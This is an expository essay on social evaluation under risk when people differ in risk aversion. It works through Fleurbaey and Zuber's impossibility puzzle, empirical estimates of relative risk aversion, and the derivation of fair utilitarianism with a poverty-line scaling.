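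The same contradiction arises if we replace the bolder person with twenty bolder people and the cautious person with twenty cautious people. Respecting unanimous preferences is most controversial when a gamble would leave some people much better off than others, so Fleurbaey and Zuber require it only when everyone is equal in every state. Advance and a sure 4 for everyone both meet this condition, so the contradiction remains.

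An evaluator can avoid this problem if the population's members and preferences never change. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2016) offers a general method for extending a ranking of riskless situations to risky ones. In one version, the evaluator replaces the distribution in each state with an equal one that she judges just as good, ignoring risk attitudes. She then adds up the expected VNM utilities people would have if they received those equal levels. In the puzzle paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber say that their new result seriously undermines this compromise once preferences or membership can vary. If some people have utility ln c and others −1/c, the sum assigned to a sure 8 changes with the mix of people, which violates irrelevance.

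The 2025 paper explores three ways around its impossibility result, one for each of the puzzle's three principles. One of them uses the equally distributed equivalent, the level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution.

| What the evaluator gives up | What she works with | Where risk aversion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Pareto | The equally distributed equivalent in each state | In society's own weighing of the states |
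| Social expected utility | Each person's certainty equivalent | In the value of each person's gamble |
| Comparing people without VNM utilities when there is no risk | VNM utilities on a common scale | In the value of every outcome, including certain ones |

### Giving up ex ante Pareto

An evaluator who gives up ex ante Pareto can find the equally distributed equivalent in each state and then take the expected value of some increasing function of it. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, identifies this as the only class of criteria that avoids serious drawbacks of the existing approaches. If four of the twenty are certain to be ruined but no one knows which four, such a criterion treats the prospect as a known inequality. It works like an ex ante criterion when the risk creates no inequality.

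Hold and Advance create no inequality in consumption, so the equally distributed equivalent in each state is the amount each person consumes in that state. The ranking then depends on the function the evaluator applies to these levels, just as it depended on φ. The twenty people's preferences don't determine which function is right, and Fleurbaey and Zuber call the choice arbitrary.

This freedom is useful because, in a utilitarian sum of VNM utilities, people's aversion to risk also determines how much the evaluator dislikes unequal consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* separates the two with a class of criteria based on equally distributed equivalents, so an evaluator can be strongly averse to inequality and only mildly averse to risk, or the reverse.

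The drawback is that she may badly misjudge how a risk looks to the people who face it. A risk-neutral evaluator treats Advance as worth a sure 6.45 to each cautious person, but any of the thirteen would swap it for a sure 1.2. Fleurbaey and Zuber think that overriding people's attitudes to risk to this extent is disrespectful unless there is some reason to distrust those attitudes. Ordinary bias gives little reason here, because the utility functions in the puzzle are supposed to represent the best assessment of each person's interests, after the evaluator has removed such things as loss aversion and attachment to the status quo.

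A better reason comes from what Mongin called spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice for incompatible reasons. Ex ante Pareto has less appeal in such cases. If risk aversion mostly reflects which considerations a person attends to, the evaluator may prefer not to use it to measure well-being. She can still follow people's preferences over sure outcomes.

### Adding up certainty equivalents

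An evaluator who drops statewise dominance but keeps the puzzle's other two principles must replace each person's gamble with its certainty equivalent and compare the results as if they were sure outcomes. Respect for preferences makes every gamble exactly as good for a person as its certainty equivalent, and irrelevance requires her to rank sure outcomes without regard to risk attitudes. Her ranking of sure outcomes therefore determines how she ranks gambles.

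In the running example, each bolder person therefore counts as having 4 under Advance and each cautious person as having 1.11, while everyone counts as having 2 under Hold. The evaluator still has to decide how to combine these amounts.

| Rule | Hold | Advance | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of certainty equivalents | 40 | 42.4 | Advance |
| Sum of their logarithms | 13.9 | 11.1 | Hold |
| Lowest certainty equivalent | 2 | 1.11 | Hold |

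In the first row, Advance totals 7 × 4 + 13 × 1.11, or about 42.4. Compared with Hold, the seven gain 14 in total and the thirteen lose about 11.6. If one more of the twenty were cautious, Advance would total 39.6 and Hold would rank higher.

In the second row, Advance totals 7 × ln 4 + 13 × ln 1.11, or about 11.1, and Hold totals 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. The logarithm has nothing to do with the bolder group's utility function, although the formula is the same. Everybody's attitude to risk is already in the certainty equivalents. Taking logarithms expresses the evaluator's concern for people whose certainty equivalents are low, and here those are the cautious. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe rules of this kind, which add up a concave function of certainty equivalents, as a version of ex ante prioritarianism. (Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off.)

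Certainty equivalents also don't depend on how utility is scaled. For example, rewriting the cautious group's utility as −0.9/c leaves their certainty equivalent at 1.11. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) recommends the method for this reason. A planner who added up utilities might give everything to whoever claims to get the most utility from it. With certainty equivalents, the planner converts everyone's utility into money before adding, which accounts for differences in risk aversion and deliberately ignores differences in people's taste for money.

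The same paper notes a drawback of the rule in the last row of the table. When everyone faces the same gamble, the most risk-averse person always has the lowest certainty equivalent, which makes that person a dictator. One cautious person would be enough to block Advance, even if the other nineteen were bolder. The economist Hayashi derives a similar result from general conditions on how society should respond to individual preferences over risks. Under these conditions, society must always rank risky prospects exactly as one individual does, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay fixed. He calls this property unpleasant.

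Certainty-equivalent rules have a more basic problem, which Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate with incomes in two equally likely states. The person facing the first gamble has the utility function √x, and the person facing the second is risk neutral.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse person | 10,000 | 40,000 | 22,500 |
| Risk-neutral person | 9,000 | 37,000 | 23,000 |

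The risk-averse person is richer in both states but has the lower certainty equivalent. If only income matters once the risk has resolved, as irrelevance implies here, ranking people by certainty equivalents violates statewise dominance.

Fleurbaey and Zuber describe a government that could fund an education programme, at future people's expense, to make those people less risk averse. The programme may raise their certainty equivalents even though it is certain to leave them poorer. A government that judged the programme by certainty equivalents might therefore plan it, and then find, whatever happened, that cancelling it would be better. The government could foresee this when it made the plan. It could avoid the reversal by using only the certainty equivalents calculated at one date, but its evaluation would then ignore what it had learned since.

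Their example compares people with different attitudes to risk, and they note that the conflict does not arise when the evaluator compares two gambles for people with the same utility function. This is true of one person's well-being, but in a society, certainty-equivalent rules can violate statewise dominance even when the same people, with the same preferences, face both prospects. The next example has one cautious person and one bolder person, and keeps the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

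| | Good state | Bad state | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: bolder person | 8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Plan A: cautious person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan A: total | 10 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Plan B: bolder person | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan B: cautious person | 9 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| Plan B: total | 11 | 2.5 | 4.05 |

Plan B has the higher total in both states, but plan A has the higher sum of certainty equivalents. Adding logarithms instead produces the same reversal.

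This table also shows why someone might want to keep certainty equivalents. Plan A gives the gamble to the person who minds it less, which seems a sensible way to share out risk. A defender can say that the value of a good match between people and risks exists before the risk resolves, so a state-by-state comparison will miss it. But the evaluator already knows that, by her own standard for certain outcomes, she will wish she had chosen plan B in both the good state and the bad state.

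She can't easily give up social expected utility and keep statewise dominance either. In Gustafsson and colleagues' fixed-population theorem, statewise dominance and their other axioms together imply social expected utility. Adding up certainty equivalents satisfies those other axioms. It satisfies individual stochastic dominance because, for anyone who maximises expected utility, a gamble that stochastically dominates another has a higher certainty equivalent. It therefore violates statewise dominance. Fleurbaey and Zuber think dropping statewise dominance is probably the least appealing response to their puzzle.

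### Using VNM utility where there is no risk

The remaining possibility is to keep social expected utility and a version of ex ante Pareto, and to accept that VNM utilities measure how well off people are even when nothing is at risk. The evaluator gives each utility function u a positive multiplier α and a constant β, and compares people by the expected value of αu + β. The choice of α and β affects how a person compares with others, but not how that person ranks gambles. Choosing them is a separate problem, and Fleurbaey and Zuber's fair utilitarianism is one solution.

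On this approach, if risk aversion is a burden, cautious people bear it in every state. In the good state of Advance, a cautious person with 8 counts as worse off than a bolder person with 8, even though both were lucky and neither is still in danger. The burden of facing a gamble is then the expected burden across its outcomes. Statewise dominance holds because the person who is worse off under the gamble is also worse off in at least one of its states.

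Many people will find it hard to accept that, when two people have the same consumption and agree about every choice between certain outcomes, one counts as worse off because of how that person would choose in a gamble nobody is offering. Fleurbaey and Zuber relate the principle of irrelevance to equal treatment of equals, the requirement in theories of fair allocation that people with the same preferences be treated alike. Irrelevance applies the same idea to people who have the same preferences over certain outcomes, even if their attitudes to risk differ.

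A well-known argument against judging people's situations without considering all their preferences is that a highly paid banker who would rather be an artist may be worse off than a lower-paid colleague who likes the work, because the job is a bad fit. One could similarly say that a gamble is a bad fit for a cautious person. Fleurbaey and Zuber don't think the banker's case refutes irrelevance, since the banker has to live with the job, whereas irrelevance concerns situations in which no risk remains. They accept that a gamble may be a bad fit for a cautious person, but think an evaluator who wants to recognise this must either use certainty equivalents, which violates statewise dominance, or count risk aversion as a burden even when outcomes are certain.

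They find two of the three responses to the puzzle reasonable: using VNM utilities throughout, on a scale that makes risk aversion a burden, and using the expected value of some other utility function that matches people's preferences over sure outcomes. The choice depends largely on whether risk aversion makes a person's life go worse or only reflects the reasons that person gives weight to. An evaluator who takes the first view can't keep irrelevance even for a suitable set of riskless cases, because the curvature of u affects the value of αu + β throughout, while one who takes the second can't keep ex ante Pareto in full.

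Using VNM utilities throughout also requires more information. Cost-benefit analysts and theorists of fair allocation often study riskless problems without asking about risk attitudes, if only because they can't observe those attitudes there. An evaluator who relies on VNM utility needs to know how risk averse people are even to divide a fixed sum of money among them.

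## Measuring how risk averse a population is

Economists infer the curvature of a utility function from what people choose or say, because no one can observe the function directly. These choices and statements also reflect things other than risk aversion.

The most direct method is to offer people lotteries. An experimenter asks someone to choose between a gamble, say an even chance of €20 or nothing, and a sure amount, then varies the sure amount until the person switches. The amount at which they switch is called the certainty equivalent. A cheaper method is to ask people to rate their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists also study decisions people already make about insurance, investments and dangerous jobs.

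| Evidence | What looks like risk aversion | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choices | A certainty equivalent below the average prize | Probability weighting; loss aversion, if the person can lose money |
| Self-ratings | A low score | A different idea of what counts as taking a risk |
| Insurance | Paying far more than the average loss | Overestimating the danger; probability weighting |
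| Investments | Holding few shares despite their higher average return | Pessimism about the market; too little wealth to spare |
| Pay for dangerous work | Demanding a large premium | Misjudging the danger; being rich enough to refuse |

Probability weighting means treating a chance as larger or smaller than it is, even when one knows the true figure. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, measured it by paying students in 30 countries according to their lottery choices. Their estimates for the whole sample imply that people treat a 12.5% chance of a loss as though it were about 22%. Someone who did this would pay up to $222 to insure against a 12.5% chance of losing $1,000, even if her utility function were a straight line and the average loss were $125. If she had $50,000, an economist who overlooked the weighting would put her relative risk aversion at about 65.

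Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, regardless of one's wealth. L'Haridon and Vieider estimate that people weigh losses 1.94 times as heavily as gains.

Pay for dangerous work is also limited in another way. If a worker wants an extra $700 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, economists divide the money by the chance and get a "value of a statistical life" of $7 million. This is a price for small chances of death, and it can't be used to predict whether the worker would choose Hold or Advance, because nobody dies under either option.

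### Differences between countries and within them

The largest international comparison is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) present in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. In 2012, the polling company Gallup interviewed 80,000 people in 76 countries, using nationally representative samples that typically included about 1,000 people. Each respondent made five choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a fixed prize or nothing. The sure sum rose or fell after each answer to narrow down the certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum the respondent valued as much as the gamble. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median household income.

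Respondents also rated their general willingness to take risks. Falk and colleagues weighted this rating and the lottery answers roughly equally, because those weights had best predicted choices in an earlier experiment with real incentives. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Region | Average score, in standard deviations from the world average |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 |
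| North Africa and Middle East | 0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 |
| South America | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |

The gap between the top and bottom regions is 0.46 standard deviations. If scores in both regions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from sub-Saharan Africa is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen Eastern European about 63% of the time.

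Differences between countries account for only 9.0% of the variation in scores. Some of the rest is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Falk and colleagues estimate that under a very conservative assumption about this noise, the true between-country share would be about three times as high, and they are confident that it doesn't exceed half. Within countries, women score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men, and older people and those who rate themselves poor at maths also score lower.

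L'Haridon and Vieider, by contrast, tested 2,939 students, mostly at large public universities, with real prizes worth up to €30 in local purchasing power. Country explains 13.3% of the variation in how pessimistically the students weighted chances of a gain, and 6.4% for losses. It explains over 30% of the variation in how sharply they distinguished one probability from another. Here too, most of the variation lies within countries, so real countries are more like the mixed twenty, and the comparison of a uniformly bold population with a uniformly cautious one is best treated as a thought experiment.

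L'Haridon and Vieider also found that students in poorer countries were more tolerant of risk, although within a country richer people are usually more tolerant. A related experiment with a representative sample of rural Ethiopians found attitudes similar to those of Ethiopian students, which suggests that the pattern doesn't arise because students in poor countries come from unusually rich families. An evaluator therefore shouldn't guess a population's risk aversion from its income.

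What best predicts a country's average differs between data sets. An analysis of the Global Preference Survey found a strong correlation with genetic diversity and a much weaker one with income, the reverse of what l'Haridon and Vieider found. They suspect that self-ratings capture more than attitudes to risk. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) has since combined the main data sets and found broadly similar patterns, with some systematic differences between methods. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of that work, the combined data cover 116 countries, and the ranking of countries is stable across representative samples.

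A stable ranking is useful, but it doesn't give the evaluator a value of relative risk aversion to use. To get one from the lottery answers, she would have to know how much a respondent would consume if they won nothing. If they would consume nothing, anyone with a relative risk aversion of 1 or more should prefer any sure sum, however small, to the gamble.

If respondents think of their whole wealth instead, the gamble is too small for curvature to matter. Suppose a bolder person and a more cautious person each have €20,000 and are offered an even chance of €20 or nothing. The bolder person's certainty equivalent is about a quarter of a cent below €10, and the cautious person's is about half a cent below. No experiment could detect that difference, even though the two disagree completely about Advance.

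### Rabin's theorem

In practice, people often turn down small gambles that are clearly in their favour. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that curvature is a very poor explanation for this. Suppose someone has a concave utility function and refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth w. Then

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

The slope of u falls as wealth rises, so the left side is at least 110 times the slope at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the slope at w − 100. The slope at w + 110 is therefore at most 10/11 of the slope at w − 100, which means every extra $210 of wealth cuts the value of a further dollar by at least an eleventh.

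These cuts compound quickly. Let a dollar at her present wealth be worth 1 unit of utility. Her first $210 of gains adds at most 210 units, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on, so even an infinite gain adds at most 210 × 11 = 2,310. Each dollar becomes more valuable as she loses money. Losing the first $210 lowers her utility by at least 210 units and losing the next $210 by at least 210 × 1.1, so losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, lowers it by at least 2,401. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining a billion dollars.

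Hardly anyone would refuse that. A person could avoid this conclusion by accepting the small bet once she was a little richer, but it would be odd if a few hundred dollars made the difference. Loss aversion is a better explanation. If losses count 1.94 times as much as gains, and leaving probability weighting aside, she needs a possible gain of $194 to risk $100 and about $3,260 to risk $1,680. Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since later authors have derived similar results for several of its rivals.

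The error becomes enormous for catastrophes. If an evaluator applied the figure of 65 from the insurance example to Advance, she would have to reject Advance in favour of Hold unless the chance of ruin was below one in 10⁵⁷. L'Haridon and Vieider avoid this mistake by assuming that their subjects have straight-line utility for gains and for losses, so that probability weighting and loss aversion account for all the subjects' caution. They think this assumption is reasonable for prizes of a few euros and agree that curvature matters when stakes are large. Their comparison of countries therefore doesn't estimate the curvature of utility, which the evaluator needs.

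### One pill in a billion

Another approach is to ask about a very large loss. In a 1998 survey, Olivier Chanel and Graciela Chichilnisky asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of $220,000 to swallow one. About half refused. Blasco and Chichilnisky point out in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (2018) that if utility were linear in money, the refusers would have to value their lives at more than $220 trillion. The usual estimates they cite for the value of a life run from $1.7 million to $7 million, which would price a one-in-a-billion chance of death at less than a cent.

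Blasco and Chichilnisky's calculations show that ordinary risk aversion can explain many of the refusals, although they set out to show that it can't. They treat being alive as owning between $1.7 million and $7 million, and being dead as owning only the $220,000. With the utility function u(x) = −x^(−γ), a person is then indifferent about the pill if γ is 10 at the low end of that range or 5.3 at the high end, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of about 11 or 6.

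They find this function implausible because, with γ = 7, it values a coin toss for $100 or $200 at only $110.30, but this assumes the person owns nothing else. In the pill calculation she owns millions, and with $2 million the coin toss is worth $150 to her, to within a cent. So the objection fails, and they accept in their conclusion that concave utility functions can account for some of the answers.

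I would not enter 6 to 11 on this evidence, however.

 

The figures depend on using $220,000 to represent death, but death isn't a level of wealth, and expected utility theory requires only that it have some utility. Even someone whose utility is linear in consumption can consistently refuse the pill if she considers the gap between living and dying more than a billion times as large as the benefit of $220,000. She would then also have to avoid almost every car journey. Few people do, so many of those who refused may have doubted the stated odds or disliked the idea of taking money to gamble with their lives.

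Some people in the 1998 survey and a 2009 follow-up said they would refuse to take the pill for $220,000, however small the chance of death. Blasco and Chichilnisky are right that expected utility cannot explain these answers. As the chance of death approaches zero, the expected utility of taking the pill approaches the utility of being alive and $220,000 richer, so under expected utility the person should accept once the chance is small enough.

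One proposed rule gives weight λ to the ordinary expected value and 1 − λ to the catastrophe, however improbable it is. If someone values her life at $3 million and λ is below about 0.93, she must refuse the pill however small the chance of death. But if λ is 0.9, she must also refuse every offer below $300,000 that adds any chance of death. People accept such chances daily for much less, so the rule fits what these respondents said better than how people behave.

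### Values an evaluator can defend

Better evidence on curvature comes from how households' consumption moves with the returns on their investments. People who are very averse to risk should demand a high average return on assets that do badly when consumption falls. The usual model wrongly uses one number for both aversion to risk and reluctance to shift consumption between years. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) therefore collects only estimates that separate the two, 1,021 in total from 92 studies.

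The average estimate of relative risk aversion was 23, and the median was 3.8. Researchers and journals tend to leave out results that are statistically weak or have the wrong sign, which Elminejad and colleagues conclude inflates the published average about sevenfold. After correction, the mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method. Their journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), again finds that the values economists use in their models are systematically higher than the estimates.

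A defensible range for a population's typical relative risk aversion is therefore 1 to 7. The lower bound is the corrected mean in economics. Some individuals will fall below it, but an evaluator would need special evidence to put a whole population there. The upper bound is the highest corrected mean in finance. Modellers most often use 10, but many simply cite a 1985 paper by Mehra and Prescott that proposed 10 as a ceiling. Higher figures from small bets are open to Rabin's objection.

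The range is wide enough to change the choice between Hold and Advance:

| Relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent of Advance | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Advance |
| 1.55 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 1.11 | Hold |
| 3 | 0.56 | Hold |
| 7 | 0.33 | Hold |

The corrected mean in economics favours Advance, while every corrected mean in finance favours Hold. Elminejad and colleagues classify most studies as economics or finance by the journal that published them, so the evaluator's choice could depend on which journals she trusts. All these figures also rely on the assumption that relative risk aversion stays constant down to a quarter of subsistence, a level of consumption far below that of most households that own investments.

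The evaluator should assign different values within the range to different members of each population, because most of the measured variation in risk aversion is between people in the same population. The Global Preference Survey can justify setting one country's average somewhat higher than another's, but its scores don't determine how much higher, and no survey can measure the risk aversion of people who are not yet born.

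## Putting populations with different risk aversion on one welfare scale

A person's relative risk aversion determines the shape of their utility function but not its scale. In the example of the twenty people, rescaling −1/c to −0.9/c changed the option with the highest total utility from Hold to Advance. An evaluator who uses VNM utilities to compare cautious people with bolder ones must therefore choose a scale and justify it.

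Fleurbaey and Zuber review several older ways of making utilities comparable. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the smallest difference a person can notice as worth the same for everyone. Later researchers took people's answers to questions about happiness as direct measures of utility. Harsanyi imagined someone who doesn't know which member of society they will be and must compare living as one person, with that person's preferences, to living as another. The first two methods work only if people's perceptions are comparable, which many economists doubt. Harsanyi's thought experiment gives a single answer only if everyone who performs it ends up with the same preferences.

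The remaining option is a convention. The evaluator picks one or two levels of consumption and requires everyone's utility function to agree there.

### Three scalings

Worst-to-best scaling gives everyone a utility of 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the best. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens called the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. Matthew Adler suggested keeping 0 at the worst outcome but putting 1 at a poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber use only the poverty line. They subtract each person's utility at the line and divide by the slope there, so that everyone's utility function has the same value and slope at that point.

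In the running example the worst outcome is 0.25, the best is 8, and bare subsistence, 1, can serve as the poverty line.

| Scaling | Bolder person's utility | Cautious person's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | (ln c + 1.386) / 3.466 | (4 − 1/c) / 3.875 |
| Worst to poverty line | (ln c + 1.386) / 1.386 | (4 − 1/c) / 3 |
| Same height and slope at the line | ln c | 1 − 1/c |

The next table compares people with equal consumption, first by slope, which determines priority, and then by height, which determines how much welfare a newcomer adds. Its last column gives the total gain to the seven and the total loss to the thirteen under a move from Hold to Advance.

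| Scaling | Who has priority | Which newcomer adds more | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | Cautious below 0.89, bolder above | Cautious, everywhere between worst and best | Advance (1.40 gained, 1.34 lost) |
| Worst to poverty line | Cautious below 0.46, bolder above | Cautious below the line, bolder above | Advance (3.50 gained, 1.73 lost) |
| Same height and slope at the line | Cautious below 1, bolder above | Bolder, everywhere except at the line | Hold (4.85 gained, 5.20 lost) |

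Worst-to-best scaling has many critics. Luce and Raiffa imagined a rich and a poor person in small gambles over a dollar. Winning the dollar is the best outcome for both, but it hardly seems equally good for both. Defenders such as Isbell and Segal reply that the scaling is a decision, made for fairness, to treat everyone's best outcome as equally important, and not a claim about what people feel.

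That reply doesn't help with Kenneth Arrow's objection that adding an option nobody wants can change the ranking. Suppose a third policy has a 1% chance of 16 for everyone and a 99% chance of 0.25. All twenty people would reject it, but the best outcome is now 16, so the evaluator has to rescale. The seven now gain 1.17 from Advance and the thirteen lose 1.32, so the choice switches from Advance to Hold. If consumption has no upper limit, there is no best outcome to fix the scale.

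Fleurbaey and Zuber also object that, on the worst-to-best scale, the consumption level at which priority passes from a more cautious person to a bolder one differs from pair to pair. If three people each have consumption of 0.75 and their relative risk aversions are 1, 2 and 3, their slopes are 0.38, 0.46 and 0.30. The person with the middle risk aversion therefore comes first and the most cautious person comes last, which is hard to justify.

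Comparing utility levels on the worst-to-best scale has an even odder implication. Suppose an accident leaves people's consumption unchanged at 2 but makes them more risk averse. Their utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so by this measure the accident is an improvement, and a government should be willing to pay to cause more such accidents.

Adler's version fails in a different place. A cautious person with 0.9 has a slope of 0.41 and a bolder person with 1.1 has a slope of 0.66, so the evaluator would take from the first, who is in poverty, and give to the second, who isn't. Under the scaling, a cautious newcomer also counts as adding more welfare than a bolder one if they will be poor, and less if they won't. This is strange because, if anything, one would expect caution to be a heavier burden for people who fall into poverty.

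Giving everyone's utility function the same value and slope at the poverty line removes these irregularities. Each person's slope is above 1 when they are poor and below 1 when they aren't, so every poor person has priority over every non-poor person, whatever their attitudes to risk. Among equally poor people, the more cautious have priority. At any given level of consumption, adding a less cautious person to the population contributes at least as much to total welfare as adding a more cautious one.

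### Transfers across the poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber call the rule that adds up these utilities fair utilitarianism, and they derive it in two ways. The first derivation assumes a fixed population. No weighted sum of VNM utilities satisfies the full Pigou–Dalton principle when people's attitudes to risk differ, so the derivation starts from a limited version. This version covers only riskless transfers from someone above the poverty line to someone below it, where both stay on their own side of the line.

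Their Theorem 1 assumes that the individuals and the evaluator maximise expected utility and that nobody enjoys risk. An evaluator then satisfies ex ante Pareto and the limited transfer principle if and only if she ranks prospects by

W(f) = E[ Σᵢ uᵢ(fᵢ) / uᵢ′(z) ],

where z is the poverty line, fᵢ is person i's consumption, and E is the expected value over states.

Ex ante Pareto leads to a weighted sum, by Harsanyi's theorem, so only the weights remain open. The weights might give cautious people a lower slope at the line than bolder people, as the utility function −0.9/c does. A cautious person with consumption of 0.98 then has a slope of 0.937, and a bolder person with 1.05 has a slope of 0.952. Moving a little consumption from the bolder person to the cautious one lowers the total, even though the transfer goes from someone above the line to someone below it. The same problem arises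 in reverse if cautious people have the higher slope, so the slopes at the line must be equal to avoid it.

This makes the choice between Hold and Advance depend on exactly where the line is. With the line at 0.9 instead of 1, the evaluator multiplies the bolder group's utilities by 0.9 and the cautious group's by 0.81. The seven then gain 4.37 from Advance and the thirteen lose 4.21, so she chooses Advance. The line is vague if she endorses only transfers from people above one level to people below some lower level. Fleurbaey and Zuber note that she may then use a different reference level for each person, anywhere between the two levels. Using 1 for the bolder group and 0.9 for the cautious group is enough to make her choose Advance.

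Theorem 1 determines slopes but not heights, so the evaluator needs a further principle to compare populations with different members.

### Social aversion to risk aversion

Fleurbaey and Zuber's principle for this is social aversion to risk aversion. It compares two prospects, f and g, whose populations differ in one member. Under f that member is a person i, and under g it is a person j who is more risk averse than i. The comparison has two conditions:

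- Everyone in each population exists in every state.
- Within each state, everybody has the same consumption, and this amount is the same under f as under g.

Then f is at least as good as g. In their 2017 working paper, Fleurbaey and Zuber called the same principle "dominance of more risk averse populations".

They define person j as more risk averse than person i if uⱼ = ψ(uᵢ) for some increasing, concave function ψ. By this definition, the cautious group is more risk averse than the bolder one, because −1/c = −e^(−ln c) and −e^(−v) is increasing and concave in v.

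Consumption may vary from state to state, as it does under Advance, but everyone must consume the same amount in any given state. A population of bolder people is often better at sharing risks, and Fleurbaey and Zuber want to set that advantage aside, so they require equal consumption, which leaves no risks to share. They justify the principle by pointing out that a more cautious person has a lower certainty equivalent for the same risk.

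Theorem 2 combines social aversion to risk aversion with the existence of a critical level of consumption, z, and with the Pareto principle for people who exist in the same states under both prospects. An evaluator who maximises expected utility satisfies all three if and only if she ranks prospects by

W(f) = Σᵢ pᵢ(f) × E[ (uᵢ(fᵢ) − uᵢ(z)) / uᵢ′(z) ],

where pᵢ(f) is the probability that person i exists, and E is taken over the states in which she does. In contrast to Theorem 1, this result holds even if some people enjoy risk. It does need at least one possible person whose risk aversion is comparable with everybody else's, and a single risk-neutral person would do. Fleurbaey and Zuber also assume, to keep the proof simple, that nobody's utility function is a combination of other people's. Seven people with identical functions break that condition, but tiny differences between them would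 restore it and leave the arithmetic as it is.

The proof begins with Harsanyi's theorem, which gives a weighted sum for each population separately. A person's weight might still depend on who else exists. To rule this out, Fleurbaey and Zuber use three equally probable states: one where the whole population exists, one where only person i exists, and one where everyone except i exists. Swapping the others' consumption between the two states in which they exist leaves each of them with the same gamble, so by the Pareto principle only i's preferences can count. That holds at every level of consumption only if the others' weights are the same whether or not i exists.

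The critical level then fixes the heights. Adding a person at z changes nothing, so everybody's scaled utility must be 0 there.

Social aversion to risk aversion requires the cautious and bolder utility curves to have the same slope at z, where they meet. If the slopes differed, the curves would cross, and the cautious person would have higher utility on one side of z. Replacing the bolder person with the cautious one there would make society better off, which the principle forbids. Suppose z is 1 and the bolder person's utility is ln c. If the cautious person's utility is 1.1 × (1 − 1/c), which is steeper at z, then at a consumption of 1.05 the cautious person has a utility of 0.052 and the bolder person 0.049. If it is 0.9 × (1 − 1/c), which is flatter at z, then at 0.95 the cautious person has −0.047 and the bolder person −0.051.

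The two derivations give the same weights, although one starts from transfers and the other from the make-up of the population. The critical level therefore also serves as the poverty line in the limited transfer principle, at least among people who don't enjoy risk. An evaluator might want to help people with less than 3 before anyone else and still think it good that someone who will have 2 is born. Fair utilitarianism can't accommodate her view, because it uses the same number for the poverty line and the critical level.

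With z at 1, the formula can also rank Hold and Advance in the table where the Pareto principle could not. In that table, the child exists in both states under Hold but only in the good state under Advance. Hold is ahead by 0.35 among the original twenty. If the child will be bold, her existence adds 0.69 to Hold and 0.8 × ln 8 = 1.66 to Advance, which makes Advance the better policy. If she will be cautious, it adds 0.5 to Hold and 0.7 to Advance, so Hold stays ahead.

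### Dividing what there is

Hold and Advance give everyone the same consumption in each state. A government that could redistribute might do better, and Fleurbaey and Zuber work out how it would divide a fixed total under fair utilitarianism.

If average consumption in a state is below the line, nobody in that state should have more than the line, and more cautious people should have more than bolder people. If the average is above the line, nobody should have less than the line, and bolder people should have more. If the average is exactly at the line, everybody should have the same. This is because people above the line have slopes less than 1 and people below it have slopes greater than 1, so moving consumption from someone above the line to someone below it raises the total.

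Under Advance, the twenty people have a total of 160 to consume in the good state and 5 in the bad state. Total utility is highest when everyone's marginal utility is equal, so each bolder person's consumption has to be the square of each cautious person's.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Each bolder person | 15.5 | 0.11 |
| Each cautious person | 3.94 | 0.33 |

Without redistribution, Hold has the higher total, at 11.35 to Advance's 11.00. If the evaluator can divide consumption in the best way under each policy, Advance has the higher total, at 14.64 to Hold's 11.94. Under fair utilitarianism, Hold is therefore better only if redistribution is impossible or too costly.

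The thirteen would still object to Advance, no matter how its proceeds were divided. Even if they shared all 5 units in the bad state, each would have only 0.38 there. Their certainty equivalent would stay below 1.93 however much they received in the good state, and under Hold they can have a sure 2.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also prove that 0-to-1 scalings can lead to extreme inequality. Suppose that in a population of twenty, one person has the utility function 1 − e^(−αc), the others have 1 − e^(−1000αc), and α is large. If average consumption is 8, worst-to-best scaling gives about 157 to the first person and 0.16 to each of the others. Nobody has preferences like these, so the proof shows only that the scaling does not rule out such an outcome.

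Fair utilitarianism keeps everybody out of poverty but then gives nearly all of the surplus to the least risk-averse person. With the same preferences, it would give each of the nineteen about 1.14 and the remaining person about 138.

### Worse off with nothing at risk

Under social aversion to risk aversion, "a common risk" includes the case in which consumption is the same in every state, so there is no risk. With a certain consumption of 2, a bolder person has a utility of 0.69 and a cautious person has 0.5, so the cautious person counts as worse off.

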